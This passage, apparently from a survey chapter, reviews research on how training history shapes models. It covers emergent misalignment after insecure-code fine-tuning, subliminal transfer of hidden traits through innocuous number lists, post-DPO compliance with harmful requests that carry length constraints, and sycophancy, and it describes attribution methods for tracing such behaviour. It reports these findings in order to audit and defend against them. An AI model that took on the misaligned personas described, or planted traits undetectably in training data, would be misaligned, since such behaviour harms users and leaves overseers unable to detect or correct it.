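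The gap shrank from 26.5 points to 4.3 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. It rounded to 0.0 points under a standard well-tuned recipe, which also gave the best accuracy in the study. That recipe used larger steps, momentum, altered copies of the images and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

The model $a \cdot b \cdot x$ from the previous section, which gives $6x$ both with $a = 1, b = 6$ and with $a = 2, b = 3$, helps to explain this. When the steps are very small, gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate $-g\,b$ and $b$ at a rate $-g\,a$, with the same $g$ in both because they share one error. Then

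$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2) = 2a(-g\,b) - 2b(-g\,a) = 0$$

so $a^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value for as long as training lasts. It is −35 for the first pair of weights and −5 for the second, which means that the finished weights contain a trace of the start even though the outputs are the same. Weight decay makes this quantity shrink exponentially, and finite steps on small batches erode it slowly.

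Das and colleagues propose that the number of passes is therefore the wrong clock. For plain gradient descent they add up the squared step sizes and divide by the batch size, and for weight decay they add up the step sizes and multiply by the strength of the decay, $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \eta_k^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{decay}} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k$$

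Here $m$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ is the size of step $k$. With their small steps and batches of 128, the first clock had reached only about 0.01 after 5,000 passes. The remaining gap was 17.4 points when the second clock reached 0.94, and less than one point when it reached 4.7. They derived the clocks from simple linear models and offer them as an organising principle for real networks, which the clocks fit approximately.

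Mutlu trained without weight decay, so the second clock stayed at zero. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would take little compute, and the history score might well fall. It might not fall to zero, though, because Das and colleagues measured average accuracy, and two networks with equal accuracy can still disagree about individual images, as Mutlu's did.

### Language models from different seeds

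Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe the largest public set of repeated runs in *PolyPythias*. They trained small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using nine new random seeds for each size, which made fifty runs including the five that already existed. Every run used the same 300 billion tokens. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the documents, so the runs can't separate the two effects.

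Much of the development was the same in every run. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, and the models began to answer better than chance at about the same step. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, also gave similar results. This agrees with *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), which found that probe accuracy in the language model BERT depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed. In two exceptions among the fifty runs, both at the largest model size, the loss suddenly spiked and performance dropped.

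Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. If chance alone would produce the same answer on a quarter of the questions, a kappa of 0.5 means the same answer on 62.5 per cent of them. Two runs with nearly equal scores could therefore answer more than a third of the questions differently. These are weak models, though, and some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing that a better model would not need to do.

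In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities the models gave to every possible next token. At first the models became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. When they started to use context, they became less alike, even though each was getting better at prediction. After that they slowly converged again. The larger models converged faster, and the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had started.

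The models converged on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had been before training. This is a concern for safety because the unusual cases that worry a hospital tend to involve rare words.

Two other papers show that traces of the seed can survive in models that perform about equally well. According to *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), small differences in starting weights and data order build up during training until they appear as statistical patterns in the text a model writes, and a classifier can use these patterns to tell models apart. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports similar traces using white-box access. The random starting weights already favour some tokens over others, and an analyst can still detect these preferences throughout later training by feeding the model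 sequences of random numbers. She can therefore determine from finished weights whether two models began from the same seed, but she cannot learn anything about the training data this way.

### When two models agree on the test

There is good evidence that what a network learns depends on its training history, but none of these experiments changes the order of large blocks of data in a language model. Mutlu changed the order of such blocks in a very small network. The language-model studies used far larger networks but changed only the seed and the shuffling of one mixed body of text. In theory, the order of large blocks, such as pre-training and fine-tuning, matters more than the order within a shuffle. The seed studies also stop at 410 million weights. The larger models in them converged faster, and Kornblith and colleagues likewise found that wider image networks learn more similar representations.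 This trend is mildly reassuring, but extrapolating it to models hundreds of times larger is a guess.

Suppose the hospital's supplier trains the triage model twice, in different orders, and the two versions differ internally but both agree with the senior doctors on 97 per cent of the 5,000 old notes. Often the doctors needn't care about the internal differences, because many are harmless. If the two models gave the same output for every possible note, as the skull networks do for every pixel, the choice between them would make no difference to any patient as long as the weights stayed fixed.

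Two versions of a model can be equally accurate on a test set and still give different answers. If they differed as often as Mutlu's networks did, about 150 of the 5,000 patients would get a label that depended on an arbitrary choice of training order. The two versions may differ even more on notes from a new clinic. Mutlu did not test the networks on unfamiliar kinds of image, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher history score predicts more trouble there.

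Internal differences also matter when someone changes or inspects a model. The two skull networks produced the same image until the researchers altered a weight in each, which made one skull wink and distorted the other. Fine-tuning alters many weights, so two hospital models that agree today could respond differently to the same correction. An analyst who has worked out what the important units do in one version can't assume her findings will hold after the supplier retrains the model, even if its score stays the same.

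The supplier can train several versions with different seeds and orders, and send a doctor the notes on which they disagree, since the data did not settle those cases. But this method can't detect a fault that all the versions share. Every version would probably learn to rely on short notes, so they would agree about the long note on a heart attack.

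## Experiments in which training data do not look like what they teach

A careful reader of the hospital model's training data could discover the model's reliance on short notes by noticing that the shortest ones are nearly always labeled "urgent". If every fault left such a trace, a hospital could check a small fine-tuning set by reading all of it. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether faults do leave such traces, using data whose contents they knew completely. Some trained models on insecure computer code, which changed the models' answers on subjects unrelated to the code. Others used only lists of numbers.

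### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, an assistant gave insecure code to a user who had not asked for it. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this produced a model that praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

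*Follow the Gradient* (2026) also reports results from control models. Models trained on secure code did not show broad misalignment. Another control kept the vulnerable code but changed the request so that the user wanted it for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. The code in this set was nearly identical to the code in the original harmful set, so the code alone can't explain the harm. A reviewer who checked only the code would have seen no difference between the harmful set and the fairly harmless one.

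Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions and in 6 per cent on 48 questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the eight were chosen afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, while the 48 were fixed in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how widely the misalignment spreads.

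Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using unfinished sentences as prompts. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but it appeared with both random seeds they tried in only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights. In three others it appeared with only one seed. Each of these three models was trained on the same code in both runs, so nobody could have told from the data which run would go wrong.

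The length of training also mattered. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill before misalignment became detectable, and in five of seven affected runs the researchers could have stopped training before that point and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Stopping early is useful to a developer who already knows what to test for, but it is less reassuring about misalignment that the test doesn't cover, because a checkpoint counted as safe if its test results showed no statistically significant difference from those of a model trained on secure code.

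### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on insecure code changes a model's behaviour so broadly. The first is that the model already has a general representation of what kind of person is speaking, and the bad code shifts it towards someone reckless or malicious. Because the model uses this representation on every subject, its answers change everywhere. The second is that the updates that lower the loss on insecure code happen to change weights that also control unrelated behaviour.

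Nadaf took an open model with 14 billion weights, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and ran the same responses through it with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious. From the differences in activations, Nadaf derived a small set of directions, which are combinations of activations that track the description. Removing these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

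These results favour the first explanation, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked much more than a change of persona. Nadaf's fine-tuned models also did not reproduce the control result that makes the original experiment striking. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

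*Follow the Gradient* describes a related explanation, in which general misalignment achieves a lower loss on the training data than a narrow habit of writing bad code, and is also more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Some of what determines the outcome is therefore already in the model before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) regards the cause as unsettled, because researchers have supported the rival explanations with different models, data and training methods. It also notes that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice produces directly harmful recommendations.

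Even harmless-looking data can change how a model presents itself. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which some models trained on outdated bird names answered as if they lived in an earlier century. A reader of the data would notice that the names were old but would probably consider them harmless. The paper also relays an objection to this whole line of work: developers rarely fine-tune on one narrow kind of data, and experimenters should mix in ordinary examples.

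### A preference carried by numbers

Insecure code at least gives a reader something to object to. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
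2. A filter discards every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators in the right format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", which is a fresh copy of the same original model, on the numbers that remain. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different phrasings.

In their version of the experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 examples, which raised the share of its answers naming a cat from 9.5 to 39.0 per cent. Kitkana and Arora (2026) note in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that student models can acquire misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

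Cloud and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the trait in the data. They asked models to judge the data, and they also put hundreds or thousands of the examples in a model's prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that neither method identified the animal. A person reading the same lists would be unlikely to do better.

The signal seems to sit at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different numbers, according to work by Schrodi and colleagues that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises. Hiding those positions during training mostly removed the effect. A reader can't identify them without the teacher.

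### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why this happens when the teacher and the student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose that training on the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For an unrelated input $x$, let $J$ be how strongly each weight affects the output at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output on $x$ then changes by approximately $J\Delta$.

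The student is still at $\theta_0$, so its output differs from the teacher's by exactly that change. If it learns to copy the teacher's output by gradient descent on half the squared error, its first step is

$$s = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To check whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $\Delta$:

$$\Delta\cdot s = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

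Because a square can't be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly in the same direction whenever the trait has affected the output on $x$. If $\Delta$ was itself a small gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step either strengthens the trait too or leaves it unchanged. This holds even when $x$ has nothing to do with the trait, which is why filtering by topic doesn't help.

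The two-weight triage model shows the effect of shared starting weights. Both models start at (0, 0), and training the teacher on a note with only chest pain moves it to (1, 0). The student trains only on notes with both symptoms, which the teacher scores 1. Matching that score moves the student to (0.5, 0.5), so its score for chest pain alone rises from 0 to 0.5, although it never saw such a note. A student that starts at (0, 3) initially scores the same note 3. Lowering that score by 2 to match the teacher moves the student to (−1, 2), so its score for chest pain alone falls from 0 to −1. Most of this student's error came from its different starting point, and correcting the error moved it away from the teacher's trait.

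The proof covers one small training step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora followed the whole process in a small classifier for handwritten digits, which had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify the digits, while the student, which started from the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average over 100 seeds, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

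The student's gradient pointed slightly in the same direction as the digit-learning gradient on 78 per cent of steps, but the two were almost at right angles. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the proof causes the effect in this network. The method is limited as a safeguard because the developer needs to know the unwanted trait to calculate which component to remove.

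### The dispute over LoRA and noise

In the usual number experiment, the teacher gets its trait from an instruction and its weights don't move, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Researchers disagree about what happens there, and part of the disagreement concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and common way to fine-tune. Instead of changing a large table of weights $W_0$, LoRA freezes it and trains a small add-on:

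$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The tables $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, the rank $r$ sets how thin, and $\alpha$ scales the result. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 64,000, or 0.4 per cent as many, so training can change the model in only a few directions.

Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8, fell to 1.2 per cent of answers at rank 256, and did not appear when they trained all the weights. Preferences for other animals peaked at other ranks. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. A student trained with one standard instruction named a wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when given that instruction, but in 12.9 per cent without it, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable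 channel. However, they used one learning rate and 10,000 examples throughout, and settings that suit LoRA may not suit training all the weights.

Hadley and Gultepe asked what links the trait to the numbers. The link might be meaningful. For example, a model told to love cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Or the link might be an accident of the weights that teacher and student share. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful links but create more accidental ones. Transfer rose 1.9-fold in Gemma, a small Google model, and 1.3-fold in Meta's Llama.

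The researchers accept that this result shows sensitivity to noise and doesn't prove that accidental links cause the effect in ordinary models. They generally tested only eight animals and one way of adding noise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), transfer among 30 colours clustered by similarity, and students often picked up shades related to the teacher's. Purely accidental links would not obviously produce such clusters.

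The two papers' main claims are compatible. Nief and colleagues changed the training method. Hadley and Gultepe changed the weights and used LoRA at rank 8 every time, so their experiment can't show whether LoRA is necessary. Accidental links could carry the signal while the training method determines whether a student picks it up. Their results differ for Llama 3.1 8B. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's students named the target animal almost every time when an instruction had given the teacher its trait. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and half the learning rate, which may account for the difference.

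Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the LoRA claim directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, by plain gradient descent, and the preference still transferred, so LoRA is not necessary. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, had found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the effect may still be harder to produce without LoRA in models of a useful size.

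Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student must start from the same weights. They used the repeated Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues released and two that they retrained themselves. They then counted how many students ended with a stronger preference than every control student.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
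|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights evidently aren't necessary for transfer, though they help a great deal. This is compatible with the proof, which gives one condition under which transfer happens and doesn't rule out transfer under others. The second row also shows that the order of pre-training data can affect what a model later learns from a list of numbers. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability, so the figures may not apply to normal practice.

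### What a reader can catch

A reader who has the relevant expertise and sees the requests as well as the answers can catch faults visible in single training examples, such as insecure code, dangerous advice or a wrong label. Reading the data can also reveal patterns across examples, like the short notes. But how far a visible fault spreads to the model's other behavior depends on the model, the random seed and the length of training, none of which is in the data.

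Counting how often each number appears in training sequences may reveal more than reading them. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher put each number first. The scrambled data kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, so an auditor with a comparison set from an unbiased model could notice something odd, but not that it concerned dogs or elephants. The scrambled data kept only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, a second family of models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in a version of GPT-4.1, where simple counts would presumably reveal less.

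An auditor can also run the data through the original model and examine the gradients, which show how training would change it. Hadley and Gultepe tried this with teachers whose trait came from a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The average gradient pointed detectably towards the right animal's vector in Gemma, and less clearly in Llama. They found no signal in the activations, and none in the gradients when the trait came from an instruction instead. They doubt that they would have recognised the gradient signal without their list of candidate vectors to compare it against.

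Whether a better version of this tool could work on instructed teachers depends on how these teachers pass a preference to a student, and studies disagree about that. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing that change in their Qwen student removed more than half of the acquired preference. Hadley and Gultepe, using different models, trained a single vector on data from instructed teachers and got no reliable transfer.

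Some training methods give a reviewer even less to find in the text. Tang and colleagues had student models write their own text and screened out animal words, while the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The preference still transferred. A reviewer of the text would have read only the student's own writing, not the probabilities that carried the signal. Inspecting the trained model may be easier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports identifying acquired traits from the student's LoRA add-on without access to the data.

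No method yet reliably predicts which hidden traits a training process will transfer, according to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*. For now, recording where the data came from may be more useful than reading them again. Suppose the hospital's supplier has its old triage model write 20,000 imaginary bed schedules to help train a successor built on the same base model. If the old model relies on short notes, the successor might acquire the same habit from schedules that contain no notes. Nobody has demonstrated this with a clinical habit, and most of the experiments concern favourite animals. But a doctor couldn't rule it out by reading all 20,000 schedules. If she knew which model wrote them, she would know which old faults to test for.

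## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

An analyst can also start from a judgment the model has given and look for the training examples that led to it, rather than reading the examples to work out what they might teach. Researchers call this training-data attribution. At the hospital, an analyst would ask which of the supplier's 20,000 notes led the model to label the man with the aching jaw "urgent".

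An analyst can answer such questions directly with counterfactual retraining, which means removing the suspected notes, training the model again from the same starting point and checking whether the judgment changes. But testing each note separately would take 20,000 training runs, and single runs are noisy. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of 50 removals in a small language model that took 2,550 runs because the researchers repeated each removal with 50 random seeds. Attribution methods estimate the effect of a removal without retraining, so the analyst can retrain only for the most likely candidates.

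### Influence functions

The best-known estimate comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to machine learning. They ask how the finished weights would shift if one training example counted very slightly more or less, and then extrapolate from that tiny change to a complete removal. For a training example $z$ and a test case $z'$, removing $z$ changes the loss on the test case by approximately

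$$\frac{1}{n}\;\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the finished weights and $n$ for the number of training examples. From right to left, the terms are:

- $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, the gradient of the loss on the training example. It measures how hard that example still pulls on the finished weights, and is zero if the model already fits the example exactly.
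- $H$, the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into a movement. The weights move a long way where the other examples resist little, and hardly at all where they resist strongly.
- $\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)$, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the test case.
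- $1/n$, the share of the average training loss that one example contributes.

The simplest possible model has one weight, $\theta$, and predicts the same severity score for every patient. Suppose it trains on three patients with scores of 1, 2 and 6, and the loss for each is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta = 3$. For the patient with a score of 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. The curvature is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing this patient changes the weight by

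$$\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L = \frac13 \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$$

which would take it from 3 to 2. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the real change is −1.5. The estimate has the right sign and is a third too small, because the formula treats the removal as a tiny adjustment when it actually takes away a third of the data.

For a mean over $n$ patients, the real change from removing one patient is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, a difference of only 0.005 per cent with 20,000 patients. If the analyst removes $k$ patients together, the ratio becomes $n/(n-k)$, so for half of the data the estimate is only half of the real change. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn more generally in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can move the weights far enough to make the approximation inaccurate, and they add a correction.

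Large models need further approximations, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has 49 billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the full Hessian by computing only its product with particular lists of numbers. They tested their estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing the 500 examples with the largest scores, one at a time. The predicted changes closely matched the real ones. For language models, researchers usually replace the Hessian with a simpler table that they can invert.

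The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, an assumption that large networks break. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train networks that far, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The two-weight triage model has such a flat direction if it trains only on notes with both symptoms. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian has no inverse. Analysts can add artificial curvature to get an answer, but then they are no longer quite estimating the effect of removing an example.

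Because the formula uses only the finished weights, it can also miss what happened during training. In the order A, B, C, the note with both symptoms raised the score for chest pain alone from 1 to 1.5. The finished model fits that note exactly, so the note's gradient is zero and the formula gives it no influence. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training, separates the question of what would happen if somebody reshuffled the data and trained again from the question of how each example affected this particular run. A hospital that wants to explain the model it bought needs an answer to the second question, while a supplier planning the next version may care more about the first.

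### When the cause is a set

Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and trains on two identical notes, each with chest pain only and a target of 1. It ends at (1, 0) and gives chest pain a score of 1. If the analyst removes either copy and retrains, the model still ends at (1, 0), but if she removes both, the score stays at 0.

Removing either note alone doesn't change the behaviour, but together the two notes account for all of it. The influence formula also gives each note a score of zero, because the finished model fits both exactly, so their combined score is zero too. There is no single responsible example for her to find.

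This can happen even when the copies aren't identical. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution on documents that state the same invented fact in different words and with different examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how language models learn grammar, acknowledges that influence scores may miss a group of sentences if only removing the whole group has a measurable effect.

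A common test of attribution methods uses groups of training examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a version with 100 models, each trained on half of the data. For each half, the researchers add up the scores of its examples, then check whether the sums rank the models in the same order as their actual losses. If the halves are random, about a quarter of them will lack both copies of a duplicated note, so the copies' joint effect will show up. But if the note has 20 copies, only about one in a million halves will lack all of them. A method could therefore do well on this test and still miss a lesson that appears many times in the data.

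### Whether high scores pick out the relevant data

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores against data whose effect they had confirmed by retraining. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each question, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set.

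With the best approximation for each case, up to 86 per cent did for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30 per cent did for sentences with "himself" or "herself". For facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, the figure was at most 35 per cent. An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time.

Some of the apparent misses may be real causes. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Most of the other high-scoring sentences in the grammar tests had a connection of this kind. The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, for example Paris without France, and only 19 per cent mentioned both. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires,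 October 23." also scored highly, which the researchers attributed to how they had rescaled the gradients. From the ranking alone, an analyst couldn't tell whether a sentence had helped the model learn the fact or only shared a name with it.

### Comparing gradients and activations

A cheaper approach leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients. A training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the loss on a test case $z'$ by approximately $-\eta\,\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z)$. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ improves the model's performance on $z'$. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up this quantity over checkpoints saved during training:

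$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla L(z',\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

TracIn uses checkpoints from earlier in training, so it can detect an example that mattered then but that the finished model fits perfectly. It works only if someone saved those checkpoints, and a large model's gradients take up enormous space. TRAK, from 2023, first uses random projections to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of random weighted sums, which roughly preserve how similar two gradients are. It then "whitens" the result, rescaling it to give less weight to directions that many examples share (Nautiyal, 2026, *Which Rollout Taught It That?*). TRAK also combines the results of several models. Plain gradient similarity, which has no correction like whitening, was consistently the weakest of the three approximations in the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues.

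Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) abandon weight gradients in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, arguing that the effect of one example is spread so thinly over billions of weights that its gradient is mostly noise. Their method, representation gradient tracing, uses the model's activations instead. For each example, it records the activations at the last token of the prompt and the direction in which the activations at the first token of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. It then ranks training examples by how closely their records resemble the record for the unwanted answer.

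The test used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned on harmless data mixed with a small number of harmful examples. Of the 250 examples the method ranked highest, 97 to 99 per cent were harmful, compared with 24 to 29 per cent for the best gradient method. The gap is large, but harmful examples stand out in harmless data, and the score measures only whether a method can find them. Tracing a behaviour to training examples that don't resemble it is harder.

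### A harmful behaviour in real preference data

The strongest success so far comes from data that nobody had planted. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied one training stage of OLMo 2, the fully open predecessor of OLMo 3. In this stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns directly from preference pairs. The developers made 378,341 pairs by sampling answers from a pool of 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and another answer, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

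Xiao and Aranguri represented each training pair by the average activations for the preferred answer minus those for the rejected answer. This difference indicates the direction in which training on the pair pushes the model. They represented each change in behaviour in the same way, using the model's answers to a prompt before and after DPO. Then they compared several hundred prompts from real users with several hundred training pairs, and grouped those with similar patterns.

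One group contained dangerous requests with detailed instructions attached. The model refused these before DPO but sometimes complied afterwards. The instructions, harmless in themselves, seemed to be the cause. The model still refused a bare request to write something abusive, but when the user added "no more than 50 words", it complied about 7 per cent of the time. A safety test that used only bare requests would have missed this.

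They averaged the behaviour's direction over 150 prompts and ranked every training pair by similarity to that average. They then either removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to 120 test prompts, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| How they chose the pairs | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 30,000 |
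|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| By gradient similarity | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| By a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| By activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activations, about 8 per cent of the data, cut the behaviour by 63 per cent. Reversing the preferences in those pairs instead cut it by 78 per cent. Removing random pairs did little, which is convincing evidence that the top-ranked set contained causes of the behaviour. The evidence from reversal is less clear, because reversing 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate to 4.96 per cent, nearly half of the improvement from reversing the top-ranked pairs. Reversing so many preferences probably weakens the training as a whole. Scores on a mathematics test also fell by about four points whichever pairs were reversed.

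In the table, both of the other methods worked better than activations for removing 3,000 pairs. The published margins of error cover only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs, which the results for random removal suggest can be a point or more.

Xiao and Aranguri read the top-ranked pairs and found dangerous requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer refused. A reviewer could have spotted the fault in any one of these pairs, and a language model that only rated toxicity did find many of them. This is a favourable case for attribution because the training examples resembled the behaviour they caused. A reviewer would have been less likely to find the behaviour itself, since nobody had thought to test for it.

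### A behaviour that filtering could not remove

Activation-based ranking did much worse on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The share of correct answers that OLMo 3 changed to wrong ones rose from 12 to 32 per cent during DPO.

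The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained no obvious source for this behaviour. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of them, and none of those showed a model abandoning a right answer under pressure. The preferred answers also agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with a version of Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed the top 60,000, but this barely changed its rate.

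Taken alone, this failure could be due to the method. Blank and colleagues took the activations for the new answers from the model after DPO, whereas Xiao and Aranguri had found that using the earlier checkpoint for both sets of answers worked better. But in a second experiment, which didn't depend on any ranking, about 75,000 pairs drawn at random from the part of the data with the strongest effect were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy. More than 70 per cent of the dataset could therefore be removed without reducing the behaviour. As with the two identical notes, tens of thousands of pairs can stand in for one another.

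Retraining revealed a cause in which models wrote the answers, rather than in individual pairs. In the part of the data with the strongest effect, a large model (Qwen3-32B) had written every preferred answer and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. DPO on this part alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when the preferences were reversed. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with different pairs of writers, and the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so this correlation can't fully separate the effect of the writers' sycophancy from that of the gap in their abilities.

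A record of which model wrote each answer would have been more useful here than any ranking of the answers. The same was partly true of OLMo 2, where Xiao and Aranguri got their lowest rate of harmful answers, 1.17 per cent, by removing everything written by the four models that appeared too often among the top-ranked pairs.

### Documents that match a behaviour

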